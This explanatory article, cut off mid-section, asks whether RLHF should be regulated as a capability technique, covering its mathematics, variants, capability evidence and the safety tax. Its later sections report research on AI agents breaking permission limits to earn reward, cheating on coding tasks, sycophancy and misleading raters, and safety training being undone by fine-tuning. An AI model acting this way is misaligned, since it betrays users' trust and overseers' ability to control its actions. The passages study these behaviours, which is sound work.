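# Should reinforcement learning from human feedback be regulated as a capability technique?

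## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what would make it a capability technique?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare the model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the first model is then trained to write answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with revisions up to September 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models that followed.

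Developers use RLHF to make models more useful, and also to make them refuse requests, admit uncertainty and stay within instructions. A capability technique is a training method that the law counts as a source of more powerful, and so more dangerous, AI. Suppose a rule limits training that makes AI more powerful, and a developer wants to use RLHF to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent to anyone who asks. If the rule covers that training run, it treats RLHF as a capability technique. Whether it should do so depends partly on what the run does to the model and partly on what "cover" means.

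### Pre-training and post-training

Developers build a language model in two phases. Pre-training is the first and largest run, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large dataset, mostly web pages. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert gives the example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with a half-sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, answers in two sentences and stops.

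Post-training is all the training a model gets after that first run. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards, and every kind of reinforcement learning. Lambert divides post-training into three types by purpose. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, mostly shapes style and hard-to-state preferences, and brings what Lambert calls a smaller bump in capabilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks whose answers can be checked.

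According to the second International AI Safety Report, which a law blog's post, *AI Safety* (2026), reproduces in part, improvements in general-purpose AI come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. If so, a rule about powerful AI that covered only pre-training would miss a growing source of those improvements.

The leading companies still use human comparisons in that later phase. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pre-training, then post-training towards the values in a written constitution, and mentions crowd workers whose tasks include "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning in the training corpus.

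### How RLHF works

The method comes from work on video games and simulated robots. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, but for many tasks nobody can write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. People can often recognise the right behaviour even when they can't define or demonstrate it, so contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The work was motivated by the safety concern that systems optimise something other than what people want, but it demonstrated the method by teaching systems new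 skills.

Most later work on reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models adapts the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). That method produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that labellers preferred to the original.

Training starts with demonstrations. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate those answers. This taught the model roughly what a helpful reply looks like.

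Labellers next ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, because one ranking yields many pairs to compare. Four answers give six pairs, and nine give thirty-six. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data include real disagreement as well as error.

From the pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The number has a meaning only through comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice from 1952, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

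P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points predicts who will win. To fit the scores to what people chose, training minimises, over all the pairs, the loss

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.0. The difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person would choose as the labeller did. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the two scores together and eventually reverse their order. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 73%, since only the difference enters the formula.

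The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them in the InstructGPT work, with no human labels attached. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for people, however, and a model that chases its score too hard will find answers that score well and that nobody likes. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Training then maximises

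E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. E is the average over the answers that π gives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved: it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. The constant β sets the price of movement. An answer that the model now gives ten times as often as before carries a penalty of 2.3β. At β = 0.1 that is 0.23 points, and an extra point of reward easily pays for it. At β = 1 it does not.

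This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) there only to make the probabilities add up to one. Take two answers that the starting model gives equally often, with the scores of 2.0 and 1.0 from before. At β = 1 the ideal trained model gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, at β = 0.5 it gives it 88% of the time, and at β = 0.1 practically always. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero whatever its score. Language models assign some tiny probability to almost any text, so this is no hard wall. Still, it suggests why RLHF with a firm penalty looks more like a reweighting of what the model could already write than like instruction in something new.

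Nothing in these steps refers to safety, and the effect of a run depends on what the labellers prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two datasets collected at Anthropic. In one, crowd workers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harm and marked the more harmful answer, which training then counted as the worse one. A reward model trained on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both gave a model that helped with most things and politely refused harmful requests. The developer with the nerve-agent problem would therefore use the same code, loss and kind of hardware as a developer who wanted livelier answers, but different prompts and instructions for labellers.

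### Variants

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the same comparisons and the same objective, but rearranges the mathematics to replace the score with the language model's own probabilities. Where the reward-model loss has r(y), DPO has β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is β times the change in that answer's log-probability during training. The loss falls when the preferred answer has gained more than the rejected one. DPO involves no reinforcement learning, and the model learns from a fixed set of pairs rather than from its own new attempts. It is cheaper and easier to run, which is why, in Lambert's account, it spread quickly among groups outside the largest companies.

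Feedback can also come from an AI model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote about ten principles and had a model apply them. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful. It answered harmful prompts, critiqued each answer against a principle, and rewrote the answer. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. The next stage mimicked RLHF. The fine-tuned model produced two answers to each harmful prompt, another model picked the better one according to a principle, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model for ordinary reinforcement learning. Humans still supplied the labels for helpfulness. AI feedback is appealing partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

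Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces judgement with a program that checks each answer, for example against an answer key for a mathematics problem or unit tests for code. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Lambert and co-workers introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024), where the method was a short final stage after supervised and preference training. It has since become the main route to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first successful cases, and OpenAI, in the system card for its later model GPT-5.5, attributes the reasoning of such models to reinforcement learning. Training may repeat the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Because a checker is much harder to exploit than a reward model, many developers also remove the KL penalty, which lets the model move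 further from its starting point.

| Method | What supplies the reward | Separate reward model | How training updates the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People's comparisons | Yes | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
| Direct preference optimisation | Comparisons, usually the same data | No | Direct steps on the comparison pairs |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI model's comparisons under written principles | Yes | Reinforcement learning, as in RLHF |
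| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | A program that checks the answer | Usually not | Reinforcement learning, often with no KL penalty |

All of these methods except DPO use the same loop of sampling answers, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers combine them. According to Lambert, the final stage of DeepSeek R1's training mixed verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. A regulator examining a run like that would find training for refusals, manners and mathematics in the same batch.

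### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Three terms help describe what such a run changes. Capability is what a model can do when it is competently prompted and tries. Propensity is what it tends to do, regardless of what it can do. Elicitation is bringing out an ability the model already has rather than teaching it a new one.

A test in Anthropic's system card shows the difference between capability and propensity. During development, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has no safeguards. When staff had the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 run an online influence campaign on its own, it scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. (Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seems to have reached its ceiling.) The score is evidence about capability, but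 how often the released model agrees to run such a campaign is a matter of propensity, which can be close to zero while the capability is unchanged. For the same reason, Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

Elicitation is the hard case to classify. Given the same task before any post-training, the base model would probably produce rambling text about influence campaigns. After instruction tuning and RLHF, it plans and runs one. If a skilled prompter could have gotten the base model to do the same, then its capability has not changed by the definition above, although many more people can now use it. Anyone drafting a rule has to decide whether that increase counts as a capability gain.

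Lambert argues for what he calls the elicitation theory of post-training, which holds that the base model sets most of the potential and post-training draws it out. On this view, post-training can greatly improve performance without a new base model. He gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions, with little changed besides the post-training.

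He thinks the theory holds for light post-training but fails for the compute-heavy kind used at the frontier. Base models trained on mathematics through reinforcement learning score better on a broad range of reasoning tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training only adjusts style. Yet even with verifiable rewards, the method strengthens successes that already occur some of the time. Developers commonly keep only the problems that the starting model solves in 20% to 80% of its attempts, because a problem it always or never solves gives training no signal. If a model once solved a kind of problem one time in five and now solves it nearly always, whether it has a new capability is partly a question of definition, which a statute would have to settle.

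### What the rule could do

"Regulated as a capability technique" can mean at least three different things, and the nerve-agent run fares differently under each.

The mildest way to treat RLHF as a capability technique is to count its computation toward a compute threshold. Some rules set such a threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. The effect of counting RLHF grows with its share of the total. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours on the reinforcement learning for R1 and 2.8 million on pre-training the underlying model, so the reinforcement learning added about 5%. An addition of that size would put a developer at 97% of the threshold over it, but would hardly matter to a developer at half. But R1 dates from January 2025, and Lambert reports that computation for post-training has grown dramatically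 since; single experiments on how reinforcement learning scales now take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

A rule could instead require approval for the method or ban it. Training a small model to refuse requests would then need the same permission as a large training run. The method would also be hard to define. A rule against "reinforcement learning" would miss direct preference optimisation, which pursues the same objective without it. A rule against training on human feedback would cover constitutional AI only because of its human labels for helpfulness, and would miss reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the variant with the strongest claim to making models more capable. A rule against "post-training" would cover all of these, but also training a base model on a few thousand written examples so that it answers a question and stops.

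In its widest sense, regulation would restrict research on better training algorithms, or its publication. This would affect people who never train a large model. Christiano and colleagues, for example, worked with Atari games. *Direct Preference Optimization* mainly contributed a loss function that fits on one line, and it made preference training cheaper for everyone, including developers who wanted their models to refuse more requests.

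An exemption, a provision that leaves a stated activity out of a restriction or a count, would also have to differ in each case. An exemption for safety fine-tuning, fine-tuning meant to reduce harmful, dishonest or unauthorised behaviour, could leave the FLOP out of the total, allow the run without approval, or leave certain research topics unrestricted. A legislator could sensibly grant one of these and refuse the others.

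## Does human-feedback training make models more capable?

An exemption for safety fine-tuning would leave few capability gains unregulated if human feedback only changes which answers a model tends to give, but more if it also adds abilities. Published results are mixed, partly because researchers have measured capability in different ways.

### InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and GPT-4

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 in two ways and got opposite results. First, they asked labellers to judge the models' answers to prompts from OpenAI customers whose prompts were not in the training data. The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate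 group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the result does not just reflect the tastes of the people who produced that data.

Part of the gap came from GPT-3's need for careful prompting. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening text, with worked examples, that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. When GPT-3 was given the best text they found, the share of comparisons that InstructGPT won fell from 85% to 71%. Prompting also mattered for questions about computer code, which hardly appeared in the fine-tuning data. InstructGPT answered them reliably, but GPT-3 could answer them too with a better prompt, and it gave the right answer about half the time on one published example.

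The second comparison used standard benchmarks, and there plain RLHF made the model worse. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pre-training data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a paragraph) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
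| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing ordinary pre-training into the reinforcement learning, with eight pre-training examples for every answer the model wrote. This worked less well when the prompt contained no examples, where the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and mixing in pre-training raised it only to 15.2. Fine-tuning on the contractors' demonstrations alone gave 15.8, so the reward model was not the only cause of the decline. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, increasing the KL penalty coefficient β a hundredfold did not recover the losses.

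Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models less accurate on benchmarks but improved some of the results of large ones. They applied the same RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness to models of several sizes and averaged each model's accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better on questions without worked examples and did about as well as before on questions with them. For large models, human feedback and worked examples seem to do much the same thing, which is to clarify what kind of answer a question calls for. The researchers caution that labellers gave their feedback in conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favoured the large models.

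They also ran RLHF on a 52-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on Python code. The feedback data contained almost no code, yet afterwards the model wrote working functions more often, whether it had one attempt or a hundred. Their answer to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no". But the original code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when it had a good prompt with a couple of code examples, so by that comparison RLHF had not added much coding ability either.

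The third result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the multiple-choice questions of a set of academic and professional exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams stems mainly from pre-training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with popular wrong answers, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF brought a large improvement, though OpenAI had not checked whether the feedback data overlapped with the test. Calibration, which a model needs to express its uncertainty accurately, got worse. Before post-training, the probability that GPT-4 assigned to an answer generally matched its chance of being right, and afterwards it matched much less well.

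The models behind all three results date from 2022 and 2023, and where the amount of reinforcement learning is public, it was small. The InstructGPT run took 60 petaflop/s-days (about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. OpenAI published neither the amount of computation nor the details of the method for GPT-4, so outsiders can't tell how much RLHF produced the 0.3-point change. The results are good evidence about light RLHF on large models, but weak evidence about the much heavier post-training that developers do now.

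### Eliciting an ability or adding one

These results fit Lambert's elicitation theory, but they could also mean that RLHF adds new abilities, since either could raise a score. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a way to tell the two apart. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget of attempts, search and further training. On their criterion, training is elicitation if it makes behaviours already in this set more frequent, and capability creation if it enlarges the set.

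The obvious test is to let the base model try many times. Researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and the trained model solves it in 50%, the one-attempt score rises by 48 points, but the base model already had a 99% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts (pass@256). If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the trained model solves it in 2%, the one-attempt score rises by 2 points, while pass@256 rises from 0.03% to 99%. An ordinary benchmark would show a much larger gain in the first case, although training added an ability only in the second.

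Large jumps alone are therefore weak evidence that a model has gained a capability. Li and Liu calculate that, under the RLHF objective, a rare answer overtakes a common one when its lead in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of how many times more common the other answer was at the start. If the other answer was a thousand times more common, that logarithm is 6.9, so at the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, a lead of 0.14 points of reward is enough, at least in the ideal solution. A model can thus go from almost never giving an answer to usually giving it without gaining any ability it lacked.

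Li and Liu think that much instruction following, formatting and style involves behaviour the base model already produces reliably, so a good deal of RLHF would count as eliciting abilities rather than creating them. Training starts to create an ability when a task needs a long chain of individually unlikely steps that ordinary sampling does not complete, and the developer adds something that changes how the model completes it, such as search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools, or another model's solutions. The type of algorithm does not determine which of the two happens, since supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can create an ability and reinforcement learning with a firm KL penalty may not.

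Li and Liu acknowledge that whether an ability looks new depends on how many attempts the model gets. An ability that usually takes 500 attempts to surface looks new at k = 100 and old at k = 5,000. The result also depends on the prompt. Bai and colleagues' coding model beat its base at every k up to 100, which would look like creation if the researchers had not also tried a better prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, notes that longer worked examples generally raise base models' scores in mathematics. For harder problems, the model's developers give no examples and count successes over many attempts. A regulator using the test would have to fix both the number of attempts and the effort that goes into prompting.

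Elicitation can still improve performance as much as using a larger model would. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of post-training enhancement: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (programs built around a model), selection among several solutions, and generation of training data. For each, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training computation that would have improved performance by the same amount. Most of the enhancements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A developer could therefore stay well under a compute threshold and match, on some tasks, a model trained with several times as much computation.

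These are estimates from other people's results, without new experiments, and the gains differ by task. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues observe that RLHF improved helpfulness, as judged by their labellers, more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. On SQuAD, however, plain RLHF lowered the full-size model's score below that of a GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters (52.0 against 58.9, with worked examples).

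### Rewards that a program can check

The large recent gains in mathematics and programming came with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, first trained R1-Zero directly from its base model, using no human demonstrations and rewarding only correct answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well but that its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released model, R1, the company therefore started with a few thousand conversational examples, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards, and then fine-tuned on about 800,000 selected samples. It used rewards from models of human preference only in the last stage.

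*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, explains that preference rewards came later because they were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the reasoning solid. That suggests checkable rewards mainly train reasoning while human preferences train manners and refusals, though the mixed rewards of the last stage also refined reasoning.

A dispute over whether training with checkable rewards adds abilities began in April 2025. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after such training, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva,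 a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems that the model solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts at an arithmetic problem will sometimes guess right, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also held for code, where a lucky guess rarely passes every test. The researchers also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could have written them itself, but this evidence is weaker because they checked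 only two problems.

Distillation, which is supervised training on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score at every number of attempts. By Li and Liu's criterion, distillation created ability here and reinforcement learning did not. A rule that regulated only reinforcement learning would have missed the training run that created ability.

Several later results support Yue and colleagues. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) presents a way to sample from a base model that favours the answers already most probable under that model. Without further training or a checker, its single answers were on par with those of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a majority vote over many answers often matches the best performance from reinforcement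 learning.

On the other side, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues for the position in its title. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) replies that reinforcement learning makes models better at small steps they can already solve, which lets them build long solutions that the base model never produced. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem needs twenty steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it produces a complete solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds more than one time in three. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) is more cautious. It interprets the evidence as showing that models may learn to combine skills from pre-training, but leaves open how far they can learn completely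 new ones.

The training formula shows why a problem that the model never solves gives no signal. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and training weights each answer by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one gets −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the problem teaches the model nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out to fix this. In each of three rounds they gave the model 256 attempts at every problem to find out where its reach ended. They then took 20 problems near that limit, had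 a teacher model write structured solutions, fine-tuned on those, and ran ordinary reinforcement learning.

They tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, close to what Yue and colleagues had reported a year before. With the teacher's solutions and the adjusted choice of problems, it rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Few problems needed a teacher, but the crucial information still came from outside the model. The result therefore supports the distillation result more than it contradicts the sceptics.

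Two other findings support the view that training with rewards can create new abilities. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to solve problems they had never solved before, provided that the reward was fine-grained instead of all-or-nothing. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features, or patterns of internal activity associated with reasoning, that were absent at the first checkpoints of reinforcement learning and clearly present at the end. These features are evidence that training does more than reweight existing behaviors, although a new feature does not necessarily let a model solve new problems.

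On balance, ordinary training with checkable rewards mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally. It can do more than that when developers add partial credit, a teacher or, perhaps, long chains of known skills. Yue and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both studied models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base model could do, and Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded what a model could solve.

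### The safety tax

Safety training can also take abilities away. The survey *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first thorough study of this for RLHF. They found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, the same areas in which InstructGPT had declined. Model merging, which combines the parameters of several versions of a model, was the most effective remedy.

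*Safety Tax* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, measured how safety training affects reasoning models. The researchers first trained models to reason, which improved their reasoning but made them less safe. They then fine-tuned the models on one of two sets of safety examples: SafeChain, which contains written-out reasoning distilled from a DeepSeek R1 model, or DirectRefusal, which teaches models to refuse outright. Both restored safety but lowered accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. DirectRefusal was more effective at restoring safety but lowered accuracy more. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety examples resembling a model's own output would reduce its accuracy less, but on the DeepSeek model where they could check this, SafeChain also reduced harmful answers by less.

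The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it shows that safety training can reduce a model's abilities, but not that human-feedback rewards do. A single accuracy score also cannot show whether the lost ability is gone or only harder to bring out, just as it cannot show whether a gain comes from new ability or from bringing out ability the model already had.

Follow-up work in 2026 treats the tax as real and tries to lower it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes up the idea of fitting the safety data to the model. It also lists earlier remedies, among them safety examples with shorter reasoning, and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026), from November, gives the tax a formal definition. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its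 performance after, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

and there is a tax whenever Δ is negative. A model that falls from 60% to 55% on a reasoning benchmark has paid 5 points. The method itself uses verifiable rewards for safety. The developers first fine-tune the model to reason about safety, then select training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally run reinforcement learning with several checkable rewards. Their aim is to improve safety without any loss of general capability. On the remedies available by 2025, the trustworthiness survey concluded that they shrink the loss but leave a slight one.

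### Which abilities moved, and by how much

The table below lists the size of the effect for each kind of reward. The rows come from different models and tests, so the numbers show only direction and rough scale.

| Training signal | What researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, InstructGPT | Labellers' choice against GPT-3 of equal size | Preferred 85% of the time, or 71% against a well-prompted GPT-3 |
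| Human preferences, InstructGPT | Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | −17.8 points, or +0.2 with pre-training data mixed in |
| Human preferences, GPT-4 | Multiple-choice exam questions | +0.3 points |
| Checkable answers, Yue and colleagues | Training problems solved in one attempt | +16.4 points |
| Checkable answers, Cai and colleagues | Test problems solved within 256 attempts | −0.5 points |
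| Checkable answers and a teacher's solutions, Cai and colleagues | Test problems solved within 256 attempts | +9.8 points |
| Safety examples, *Safety Tax* | Reasoning accuracy | Lower, and more so with direct refusals |

The difference between one attempt and 256 matters more to users who can't check the model's answers. Yue and colleagues say they chose pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness. A programmer with a set of unit tests can run a base model 256 times and keep the version that passes, so reinforcement learning saves that programmer computation and little else. Someone who asks for a chemical synthesis and can't check the answer gains nothing from one correct reply among 256. In that person's hands, a model that is right half the time on the first attempt is far more dangerous than one that is right 2% of the time, even if both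 have the same capability by Li and Liu's criterion.

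## What does human-feedback training do to a model's behaviour?

People who can't check a model's answers depend on its propensities, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, keep to its instructions and admit what it doesn't know. Developers use human-feedback training largely to set these propensities, and it usually moves them in the intended direction. But the reward can only reflect what a rater or grading program sees, so training can also teach a model to hide bad behaviour or make it look good.

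### Refusals, instructions and admitted ignorance

The intended effects are clearest in the early language models, because researchers compared the same model before and after this training. Ouyang and colleagues counted how often a model invented facts in tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, such as summaries. GPT-3 did so in 41% of cases and InstructGPT, the version trained on human feedback, in 21%.

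Developers now publish measurements of this kind with each new model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and lists the improvements it claims. Google reports that hallucinations, which are confident false statements, fell by more than two thirds, and that overreach, where a model presses on with a task it can't do, also fell. It also reports that Argon produces less forbidden content than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz broadly accepts the direction of these changes but complains that Google gives no way to interpret many of the scores, and that it compared Argon with whichever older model made Argon look better, most clearly in the tests of flattery.

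Such figures compare two finished products that differ in pre-training, fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning all at once, so they can't show which stage caused the difference. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate the stages. It took pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only supervised fine-tuning on Google's usual mixture of examples, and compared them with the released models, which also had reinforcement learning. The team measured how often each model chose wrongly in ethical dilemmas, refused harmless requests that looked harmful, answered harmful ones, and cheated on a programming task with a timer. It also graded the models' responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two sets of models scored almost the same. So for Gemini, supervised fine-tuning seems to account for most of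 the safety behaviour, and reinforcement learning for little of it. The team did not expect this, and warns that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

Reinforcement learning can also undo part of what a model learned by imitation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applied character training, which teaches a set of written values in stages, to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model lied less on the factual questions of MASK, an honesty benchmark, after learning from synthetic documents and supervised examples, but its lying returned close to the original rate after reinforcement learning under a written constitution. The improvement in refusals lasted better. In one published example, every character-trained model refused a request that the original model had answered harmfully.

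Rewards for safe conduct do work when they measure it directly. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained AI agents on tasks they could finish honestly, but where breaking a limit on what they were allowed to do was an easier way to earn the reward. Agents rewarded only for results learned to break the limits, and violations could become frequent even when such tasks were a minority of the training data. Agents that also received checkable feedback on the limits learned to respect them, including in new tasks and under new wording. When given wider permissions, these agents adjusted their behaviour to match, so they had learned more than a habit of refusing.

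Later fine-tuning can weaken or remove a model's safety behaviour. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) shows this in tests on several models, whose general knowledge did not suffer. However, safety training can persist through further training for helpfulness, as Plaut found for AI agents in work summarised by *ClawSafety* (2026).

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. RLHF produces it if raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, because the reward model learns that preference along with the useful ones, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to satisfy it.

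The formulas for RLHF show how strongly. Suppose that raters choose the agreeable answer over an equally good blunt one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model this corresponds to a gap in reward of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2 points. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the ideal trained model gives the agreeable one in the proportion

P(agreeable) = σ(0.2 / β).

At β = 1 that is 55%, the same as the raters' rate. At β = 0.1 it is 88%, and at β = 0.02 the model almost never gives the blunt answer. A small β therefore turns a weak preference among the raters into a nearly uniform behaviour in the model. Real training stops well short of this ideal solution, but it moves the model towards it.

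*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that people approve of flawed answers when the answers are sycophantic, and that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic.

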